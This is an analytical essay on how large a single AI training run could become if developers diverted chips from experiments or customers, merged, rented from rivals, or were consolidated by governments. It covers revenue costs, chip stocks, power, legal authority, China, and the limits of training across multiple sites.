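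Even so, a developer that wants to make one run suddenly larger would probably lose least by pausing experiments. It can double the run by taking half of the other research chips, and if it pauses the least promising experiments first, it loses less than half of the value of that research.

### What taking chips from customers would cost

Anthropic would lose roughly $18 billion in revenue if it served no customers for 100 days, based on third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $17 billion, or $184 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Redirecting half of its inference chips for the same period would cost about $9 billion if revenue fell in proportion. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, and at that rate 100 days without customers would cost $22 billion.

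Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If a third of that went to serving customers, the upper limit in the first half of the year, 100 days of inference cost about $3.6 billion. Anthropic would therefore give up about five dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute it freed.

At that rate, a company would do better to rent extra chips, even at several times the normal price, if any were available. Anthropic already pays a premium to get compute quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company blamed the loss mainly on two items, one of which was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

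The five-to-one ratio could be too high. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* attributes 48% of Anthropic's revenue to sales through cloud partners. Some of those customers use Claude on chips that the cloud companies control, so diverting Anthropic's own fleet would not cut them off. If none of that revenue were at risk, the ratio would fall to a little under three to one.

OpenAI's inference was much cheaper to divert in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion, or $3.6 billion per 100 days. Half of its $16 billion compute bill went to inference, or about $2.2 billion per 100 days. OpenAI therefore earned about $1.60 for each dollar it spent on inference compute. The difference from Anthropic probably comes largely from the many ChatGPT users who pay nothing. OpenAI could cut their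 usage limits or move them to smaller models before it turned away any paying users.

Losing revenue for 100 days would not bankrupt either company. It would have added about a sixth to OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.92 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Sacra, and $69.8 billion of compute commitments due over the following 12 months. It could cover those commitments and the $18 billion in lost revenue, with money left for some of its other costs.

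Losing customers permanently would be worse than the interruption itself. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on usage, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of the total. If a 100-day interruption drove away a fifth of its business permanently, Anthropic would lose $16 billion a year at October's rate, so each year's loss would nearly match the cost of the interruption.

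Some customers also have contracts. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver at the end of September, and it could face claims for damages if it stopped delivering. Developers that rent out chips have a similar problem with their tenants. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a SpaceX filing showing that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's compute. If SpaceX took those chips back for 100 days to train its own model, it would give up about $4 billion in rent.

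### Whether developers already choose the best split

A sceptic could reply that a large diversion would be irrational because developers already put their chips where they are worth most. If another thousand chips were worth more in training than in inference, the developer would already have moved them. It would stop when the last chip in each use added the same value, and any large move after that would leave it worse off.

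A simple model gives an idea of how much worse off. Suppose that the value a developer gets from its fleet is:

**Value = run^a × experiments^b × inference^c, where a + b + c = 1**

The best split then gives each use a share of the fleet equal to its exponent. If OpenAI's split at the end of 2025 was the best one, the exponents are about 1/6 for the run, 1/3 for experiments and 1/2 for inference. Doubling the run cuts experiments and inference by a fifth each and lowers value by only 7%. Tripling the run lowers value by 21%, and making it five times as large lowers value by 66%. A run six times as large leaves nothing for the other uses, so value falls to zero.

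Nobody has measured these exponents, and a company that suspended inference for 100 days would still be worth something. But in any smooth model, small departures from the best split lose little value, and the loss grows much faster than the departure. The objection is therefore strong against a sixfold diversion and weak against a twofold one. A developer might double a run because it changed its plans modestly or slightly misjudged the best split.

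The way developers split their compute has not been very stable. Research went from about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending to about 50% in a single year. Anthropic, which competes for many of the same customers, spent most of its compute on research in the first half of 2026. The best split may differ between companies and change quickly, or developers may not know what it is. Either way, today's split is a poor guide to what a developer would do in different circumstances.

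### What could change the best split suddenly

Developers would have reason to move far more chips to a single training run if they got strong evidence that it would be decisive. Smaller runs might show a steady trend that pointed to a very valuable ability, such as doing AI research without human help, at five times the current scale. Or a rival might do an unusually large run and get a much better model than anyone expected. That would be more convincing than a forecast, and more urgent, because the rival would already have the model.

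The gain from a diversion could outweigh the lost revenue. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. An $18 billion loss is about 2% of that, so a diversion would make up for the loss if it raised the company's expected value by that much. If it also drove away a fifth of the business permanently, the gain would have to be closer to 20%. That is a lot to expect from one model, though perhaps not if the model gave the company a lasting lead.

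A few people could decide to pause a company's sales based on a mistaken belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share. If they became convinced that a single training run would decide the race, ordinary shareholders might be unable to stop them from pausing sales.

The best split could also change if AI does much more of the research. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Rijo quotes a new passage in the amended filing where Anthropic warns that it "may imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

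Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about a post on this subject, explains how demand for compute would change if AI made researchers more productive. The post uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. The return on an extra chip then depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI doubled the productivity of a company's researchers and the price of compute stayed the same, the company would want twice as much research compute, so a developer that used half of its compute for research would want to use all of it.

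The price would change, as the post's author concedes, because the company would have to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. Most of the extra compute would go to experiments and to running the AI researchers, so the largest run might not grow and could even shrink. But the developer would then have far more chips in research, which it could move to a single run without turning away customers.

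A slump in demand would also make a large run cheaper. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and would owe most of that even if its customers left. Idle inference chips earn no revenue, so training on them would cost little beyond the rent the company already owed. If a third of OpenAI's fleet had been idle at the end of 2025, the company could have tripled its largest run without pausing experiments or turning away customers.

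## How much a merger of developers or a government could add

If the five leading developers had put all the chips they used at the end of 2025 into one training run, it could have been about 21 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. A run using all the AI chips in the United States could have been about 39 times as large, and one using all the AI chips in the world about 55 times. A year later, these multiples are more than twice as high, because the world's stock of chips has grown much faster than the largest run.

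The table assumes 100-day runs at 40% utilisation in 16-bit and gives their size as a multiple of 1e27 FLOP.

| Chips assigned to the run | End of 2025, million H100e | Multiple | End of 2026, million H100e | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| Five leading developers | 6.1 | 21 | 18 | 60 |
| All chips in China | 1.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 13 |
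| All chips in the United States | 11.5 | 39 | 28 | 95 |
| All chips in the world | 16 | 55 | 39 | 130 |

The rows for the two countries use shares from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The figures for the end of 2026 are extrapolations based on about 5 million H100e each for OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated from their reported spending and power, and on the assumption that the other three developers grew as fast as the world's stock. With the 25 million H100e running in mid-2026, the multiple for the whole world was 86.

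Nobody could assign all the world's chips to one training run. The US and Chinese governments and every large technology company would have to cooperate, and all other AI services would stop for more than three months.

### Renting from a rival

A developer can also get a competitor's chips without a merger, by renting them. Under a deal agreed by May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has roughly 300,000 H100e, enough for another run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Those chips equal about a quarter of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and about half of SpaceXAI's.

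SpaceXAI could spare the chips because it was expanding Colossus 2, now the largest AI data centre in the world with 1.475 million H100e. It now rents out computing capacity more generally, and Epoch AI notes that Google is another customer.

Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus compute, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium, but whether it does depends on how much of Colossus 2 the contract covers. At $2 per H100-hour, Colossus 1 alone would cost about $5.3 billion a year. The remaining $9.7 billion would rent another 550,000 H100e, or more than a third of Colossus 2 at its present size. If Anthropic gets less than that, it is paying more than $2 per H100-hour. The rental may account for 75% of the expensive short-term compute that contributed to Anthropic's loss in the third quarter.

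The handover seems to have been quick, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. A full quarter's rent would be $3.75 billion, more than the increase, so Anthropic probably began paying partway through the quarter or at a reduced rate. By comparison, SpaceXAI took more than five months to expand Colossus 1 from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's records of the largest data centres.

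This deal would be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Ten such rentals would have required almost a fifth of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, and most owners already have customers or uses for their chips. Prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch thinks buying by Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. A developer that tried to rent several million H100e at once would push prices up much further.

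### A joint project of the five largest developers

A joint project could be very large even if the developers kept serving their customers. If half of their combined compute went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, they had about 3 million H100e for research at the end of that year. That would have been enough for a run ten times as large as Astra's, and larger than any OpenAI could have done with its whole fleet.

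Pausing experiments would probably also set back a joint project less than it would one company. Five competitors presumably test many of the same ideas, because they keep their results secret. If they shared results, they could drop the duplicate experiments and free some chips without losing any research.

But OpenAI and Anthropic cannot pool chips they do not own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A joint project would need these companies to let it move computing time between customers, or at least not to object.

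The chip owners could in principle assemble a larger fleet than the developers. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That would be about 11.4 million of the 16 million H100e then running, enough for a run 39 times as large as Astra's, but to use all of it they would have to cut off their tenants, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google could do the most without a partner, because it is the largest owner, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and also has one of the leading developers. It had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, nearly 14 times what Astra's run needed, though it would have to cut off its cloud customers to use them all.

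### Governments' own clusters

Governments own too few AI chips to do a record-sized run without private companies. The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year over that period, compared with 1.8-fold for public ones. Epoch's dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025, so the exact split is uncertain.

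The largest known public machine in May 2025 was El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* estimates that it had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus 1. Colossus 1 then had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, so El Capitan had the equivalent of fewer than 50,000. If El Capitan did nothing else for 100 days, it could do a training run at most a sixth as large as Astra's.

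Several governments are backing much larger clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a South Korean national programme for 260,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a plan by HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, for up to 600,000. At about 2.3 H100e per chip, the Korean chips could support a training run twice as large as Astra's, and HUMAIN's could support one nearly five times as large. But companies had deployed just under 5% of the chips in the pipeline that Air Street tracks, and about 80% had only been announced.

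### What an "AI Manhattan Project" could do

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run such a project could carry out. It assumes that the US government would start the project, consolidate private companies' compute, and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.4% or 0.8%, which is about $122 billion or $244 billion a year).

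They concluded that the project could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That was 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, then the largest known run at about 4e26 FLOP. A run that size would put the project about two years ahead of the usual trend.

Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. First, they calculated that if the project spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and chips gave 1.3 times as much performance per dollar each year, it could perform 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days. Second, they added the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion after depreciation, to projected Nvidia sales to US buyers of about $230 billion a year, based on the existing trend. Together, these would provide about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027.

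They convert those 27 million H100e into about 3e29 FLOP, which looks too high. At the 40% utilisation used in their other calculation, the chips would perform about 1.8e29 FLOP in 100 days, close to the headline figure. That estimate also assumes 8-bit training. In 16-bit, the same chips would perform about 9e28 FLOP, or 90 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's run.

#### Redirected chips and new chips

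Most of the 500-fold increase would come from redirecting chips to a single run. About 9 million H100e were running worldwide in mid-2025, roughly 6.5 million of them in the United States. If all the US chips had worked on one 100-day run, with the same 8-bit format and utilisation, they could have done 4.4e28 FLOP. That is 110 times Grok 3's compute, though the switch to 8-bit may account for a factor of two. Going from 6.5 million to 27 million H100e would multiply the run's compute by only another factor of four.

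The project would mostly take over chip purchases that would have happened anyway. Berg and Ho note that its budget is in line with what US companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware. Its lead over the normal trend therefore comes from concentrating chips in one run. A government that wanted more compute than this would have to increase chip production, which takes much longer.

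In a footnote, Berg and Ho estimate the effect of consolidation alone. If a national project gave its largest run the same fraction of its chips as a company does, pooling chips would make that run four to five times as large. At the usual growth of about four times a year, that equals roughly a year of scaling.

Later estimates of the stock give a somewhat larger effect. At the end of 2025, the United States had 6.6 times as many AI chips as OpenAI, the largest single user, and OpenAI's whole fleet was six times what Astra's run needed. Multiplying the two gives the 39 in the table. A national project that kept up its experiments and inference could therefore do a run about six or seven times as large as Astra's. To reach 39 times, it would have to stop nearly everything else.

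#### How the projections have held up

The number of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. The United States should have about 28 million H100e running at the end of 2026, a year before their projection reaches 27 million. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the figure is about 22 million, still well ahead of their projection. Companies have also spent far more than Berg and Ho assumed, with worldwide capital spending on AI approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If the stock grows 2.6-fold again in 2027, a national project could do a training run of about 5e29 FLOP in 8-bit by the end of that year, two and a half times their estimate.

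Their estimate of the power needed has proved less accurate. They calculated that 27 million H100e would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. They considered only a run at a single site, the hardest case for power supply, and thought the government could power it. They suggested it could use some of the 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants due in 2027, or take power from existing plants near the large data centres planned at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. Taking it from existing plants would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

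The true requirement seems to be about three times higher, judging by recent data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts for 1.475 million H100e, and that OpenAI's Abilene site draws 824 megawatts for 1.019 million. At those rates, 27 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts, more than the combined 15.7 gigawatts of the 99 data centres that Epoch covers. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips at 40% utilisation draw only 40% of their full power, although data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity.

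Newer chips would reduce the 22 gigawatts somewhat. But putting all the chips at one site would take about 12% of Texas's generating capacity, or more than a third of Pennsylvania's, on top of what companies had already planned there. Chips that stay where they are already have power, so this is mainly a problem if the project uses a single site.

### What legal powers a government would need

A government could buy computing time from willing owners, but it would need legal authority to get chips from unwilling ones. In the United States, that authority would most likely come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. Berg and Ho point out that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar power to put its own orders first.

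The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract for national defence and to perform it before its other work. Under such a priority order, the government could buy 100 days of computing from Amazon or Microsoft and receive it before the computing they have promised to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, for instance by ordering cloud companies to reserve half of their chips for a national project. It protects companies that comply from damages claims by customers they fail to supply on time.

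The Act's definition of facilities includes buildings and the services related to using them, which seems to cover data centres and the computing they sell. But nobody has tested this reading on a large diversion of AI chips, and owners could challenge it on several grounds.

The owners could dispute whether the purpose is "national defence", which under the Act includes military and energy programmes, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model for the armed forces would probably qualify, but a general race to build the most capable AI is less clearly covered. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. The owners could dispute whether this requirement applies to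 computing time and whether the finding is justified.

Some companies could also refuse on the grounds that they do not sell what the government wants to buy, since the regulations for priority orders let a supplier reject an order for a service it does not perform. This would not help Amazon, Microsoft and Google much, because they rent out AI chips. Meta would have a better argument because it has no cloud business. The government could answer that the statute itself applies to anyone capable of doing the work.

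In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act in a much milder way, to make developers report training runs above 1e26 operations. Critics said this stretched a law about industrial production too far. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving the dispute unresolved.

The Act no longer lets a president requisition property. That power lapsed in 1953 and Congress formally repealed it in 2009, so Berg and Ho go too far when they suggest that the Act could be used to requisition resources for generating energy. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A provision from the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but it covers articles and materials for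 the armed forces, a description that doesn't fit computing well. To seize data centres outright, a president would probably need a new law, which Congress could pass quickly in an emergency.

The Defense Production Act could also help with a voluntary merger, because it lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. That would remove one of the main legal obstacles to a joint project of the five developers.

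### How much a government could really collect

Forecasters disagreed in 2023 about whether one actor could suddenly do a far larger training run. One side assumed the world's AI chips could together perform 1e22 FLOP/s, or 1e29 FLOP in about four months. A single buyer might get a tenth of the supply before prices became prohibitive, which would still allow a run of 1e28 FLOP that year.

The other side replied that this total included every AI chip ever sold and was based on more than twice the H100's real speed. It argued that even the US government could collect at most 30% of existing hardware, and would increase the size of its runs in stages rather than risk billions of dollars on a single attempt. It thought the government might manage 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2024, but found a run of 1e29 FLOP within four years implausible because factories would first have to make many more chips.

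The sceptics were right about 2023. Companies had sold only about 1.7 million H100e by the end of that year, and a four-month run on all of them could have performed about 7e27 FLOP in 16-bit, less than the run that one buyer was supposed to manage. Factories then made many more chips. At the end of 2026, 30% of the world's stock is about 12 million H100e, enough for a 100-day run of 4e28 FLOP, or 40 times Astra's. A run of 1e29 FLOP of the same length would take about three-quarters of the world's chips, slightly more than the United States has.

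The 30% limit was a guess, but some discount of this kind is reasonable. US companies often build data centres abroad, so the chips they own are not the same set as the chips on US soil, although the two sets happen to be about the same size. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have or plan large sites. The US government could put pressure on an American owner of chips there, but the host government could object or cut off the power.

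Owners at home would resist too, and compensation would be expensive. Renting all 28 million H100e in the United States for 100 days at $2 an hour would cost about $135 billion, slightly more than the country would spend in a year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The owners' losses could be several times that, because some companies earn much more from their chips than the chips cost to rent. Hospitals, banks and government agencies that rely on the same data centres would want exemptions. A government would meet much less resistance if it took only the chips used for research.

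A war would give a government its strongest reason to consolidate, but it could also stop the supply of new chips. Berg and Ho give the example of a conflict over Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Losing that supply would seriously weaken the part of their projection that depends on purchases up to the end of 2027. It would affect chips that are already running only through repairs and spare parts, so redirecting those chips might become the only way to do a larger run.

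A full national consolidation would be almost impossible to keep secret. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, who would notice if its service stopped. A project that took only research chips would be easier to hide, but thousands of researchers would still notice that their experiments had stopped.

### China's capacity to consolidate

China has stronger powers to direct private companies than the United States, but far fewer chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips had reached China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or 1.6 million after allowing for installation. A Chinese national project at that time would have had about as many chips as OpenAI.

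The estimate is very uncertain, since the range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Published Chinese figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a total of 788 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit (about 0.8 million H100e) for June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 exaFLOP/s (about 1 million H100e) for the end of the year. That forecast is not far below Epoch's total without smuggled chips, and official statistics might well leave those chips out. The Federal Reserve (2026) similarly treats data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

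Companies own much of this hardware, and the "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data refers to firms based there, not to the state. But the government heavily influences where they build. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the state-led "East Data West Compute" project, which aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaFLOP/s in 32-bit by 2025. In 2023, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 also lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. The US Defense Production Act included the same kind of power until 1953.

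The chips would be harder to combine, because a national project would have to use both Chinese and Western ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, which would need almost a year to do a run the size of Astra's. Epoch expects the site to reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Chinese chips also have worse software, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains, so developers prefer to train on Western ones when they can get them.

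Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which US export rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this rented computing power. Renting adds to what the companies can use in normal times, but Beijing could not requisition the foreign data centres, and the United States could try to cut off access in a crisis.

China's disadvantage is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If China's stock of compute has grown more slowly than the world's, the table's estimate of 3.9 million H100e is too high. Even that estimate is less than OpenAI should have at the end of 2026.

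A Chinese consolidation might still be harder for outsiders to detect than an American one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about who the customers are, and proposes requiring sellers to identify them. Such rules would reveal more about the chips that China rents or buys from abroad, but little about a training run on Huawei's chips inside China.

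## How much of the world's stock could work on a single run

A developer that assigned its whole fleet to a single training run could probably use about half of the fleet's nominal computing power, and a project that took over all the world's chips could use perhaps a fifth of theirs. Chips in the same run have to exchange data constantly, but most of the world's chips sit in separate buildings, on networks not designed for one shared calculation.

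### One training step

Developers split a large training run mainly by data. They divide the chips into groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model. In each step, the groups process different parts of a batch of text that often contains tens of millions of tokens. Each group computes a gradient, which describes how the parameters should change to predict its part better. The groups then exchange and average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy, so all the copies stay identical. The next step can't start until the exchange finishes, so every group has to wait for the slowest one.

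Chips within a group split up the model's layers, and even single matrix multiplications, so they exchange intermediate results many times in each step. Microsoft arranges the racks at its Fairwater site in Atlanta in three dimensions to keep cables short, because even tens of metres of extra fibre cause measurable delays, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Developers therefore usually keep a group inside one building and let only the exchange between groups cross long distances.

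The time for that exchange depends mostly on the size of the model and the bandwidth of the link:

**Exchange time = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth) + travel time**

A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link of 10 terabits per second carries it one way in 1.6 seconds. If the averaged gradient comes back only after every gradient has arrived, the exchange takes 3.2 seconds. Distance adds little time, since light crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes to send the gradient one way.

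### Limits from batch size and latency

A few seconds matter less when each training step takes longer. A developer could lengthen the steps by using bigger batches, which also give a more accurate gradient. But beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, more text improves the accuracy very little, so the chips that process the extra text are mostly wasted.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a very large model, with 72 trillion parameters, that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Epoch extrapolates from research by Bergsma and colleagues to put the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model. At Epoch's batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To keep the exchange of data between sites below 5% of that time, each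 link has to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

The problem gets harder as runs grow. In Epoch's extrapolation, the critical batch size rises only with the square root of the amount of data. Suppose a developer puts ten times as much compute into a 100-day run and splits the increase evenly between model size and data, making each 3.2 times as large. The run must fit 1.8 times as many steps into the same 100 days, so each step is shorter, while the gradient is 3.2 times as large. Exchanging gradients therefore takes up 5.6 times as large a share of each step unless the developer adds bandwidth.

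Bandwidth is cheap compared with chips, though. Epoch's example has 23 sites in the eastern United States on a 4,800 km ring of fibre, with the equivalent of about 9.3 million H100s, almost twice the fleet OpenAI should have at the end of 2026. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Even if the chips stopped calculating whenever the sites exchanged data, a 100-day run would take only five days longer. The example is weaker evidence about chips that already exist, because it assumes that the network is built first and that the problems of coordinating chips inside each site are already solved.

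Latency alone hardly limits runs of this size. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training could keep growing until 2030 and looked for a "latency wall", the point where unavoidable delays cap the size of a run. It considered US sites on an 11,000 km loop, where each exchange spends 110 milliseconds in transit. A 300-day run could fit 240 million steps, and with batches of 60 million tokens it could reach 6e31 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a 100-day run could reach about 7e30 FLOP, about 50 times what all the chips running at the end of 2026 could perform. The newer, larger estimate of the critical batch size raises these limits.

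Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* described a tighter limit from the same period. In it, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that three-month runs above 2e28 FLOP would be inefficient with the technology of the time, because chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. A run of that size would be 20 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's and would need about 6 million H100e. Nvidia's newer racks, in which 72 chips share very fast links, have probably raised the limit. Epoch's 23-site example reaches 5e28 FLOP at 30% utilisation, but no developer has reported a run close to either figure.

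### The largest single sites

A developer avoids the long-distance problem if a single site is big enough for the run. Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table compares its estimates from late November 2026 with the 39 million H100e that should be running at the end of the year, and with the 290,000 H100e that Astra's run probably used.

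| Site | Users | H100e | Part of running stock | 100-day run, multiple of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 3.8% | 5.1 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.6% | 3.5 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 2.1% | 2.8 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 2.0% | 2.7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 2.0% | 2.7 |

So OpenAI could more than triple the size of its largest run using the Abilene site alone. But a site's total is an upper limit on what a run there could use. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they are within about 10 km of each other and have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Operators also divide sites between jobs and customers. Three companies share Colossus 2, for example. The estimates are also approximate, with about 80% of Epoch's power estimates falling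 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100e. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, somewhat faster than the world's stock, and the largest site's share of the stock rose from about 3% at the end of 2025 to about 4% a year later. This share may not rise much further. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that the site of that name will have 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, and the next sites clearly above that size are due only towards the end of the year. The largest of those, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should have 3.5 million H100e by November 2027. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold during 2027, that campus will hold between 3% and 4% of it.

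Most chips are at much smaller sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 data centres it tracked held 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. They averaged roughly 150,000 H100e each, about half of what Astra's run needed. Since Epoch looks for the largest sites first, the other 56% is probably in smaller ones.

### What companies do across sites

Developers already train models across several buildings. Google reportedly used more than one data centre for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and it trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, with each building processing a different share of the data. Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four buildings close together for Gemini 2.5, perhaps all on its campus in New Albany, Ohio, and estimates that the run took between 5e25 and 5e26 FLOP.

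Google's sites suit this approach because many of them are close together. datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026* describes one cluster of campuses around Omaha and another around Columbus, Ohio. Epoch's records suggest that each cluster had about 510,000 H100e by mid-2026, counting a site in Lincoln as part of the Omaha cluster. No single site in either cluster is among the five largest, but either cluster could do a run nearly twice as large as Astra's if Google linked its campuses well enough.

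Microsoft makes the strongest public claims about training over longer distances. It has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, says that a network of sites supports a single training job. But that job may be a loose collection of tasks, which wouldn't require one synchronised calculation across both states. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that training has changed from one monolithic job into a range of workloads, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that the network lets the company move these between sites.

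TechInformed reports that OpenAI is among the users of this network. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in several data centres at once, but not how far apart they were or how much efficiency it lost. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, has suggested that linked sites would need to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. Nvidia has tested a link between two data centres 1,000 km apart on a model with 340 billion parameters.

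### Exchanging updates less often

A developer without petabit links can let each site train for longer between exchanges. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites exchange their changes. This reduces traffic by a factor of up to 500 with a small loss of quality. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one piece of the model at a time while training continues, and uses 4 bits per value.

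Sending fewer bits per value seems to do little harm. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that exchanged updates over long fibre links. With 5 bits per value, the model's final error was only about 0.4% higher than with a perfect link. At that precision, our trillion-parameter update would take about half a second to send instead of 1.6 seconds. But the simulated model had only 22,000 parameters. In a short test on a language model with 70 million parameters, even 1 bit per value was enough early in training. How much precision a large model needs late in training remains unknown.

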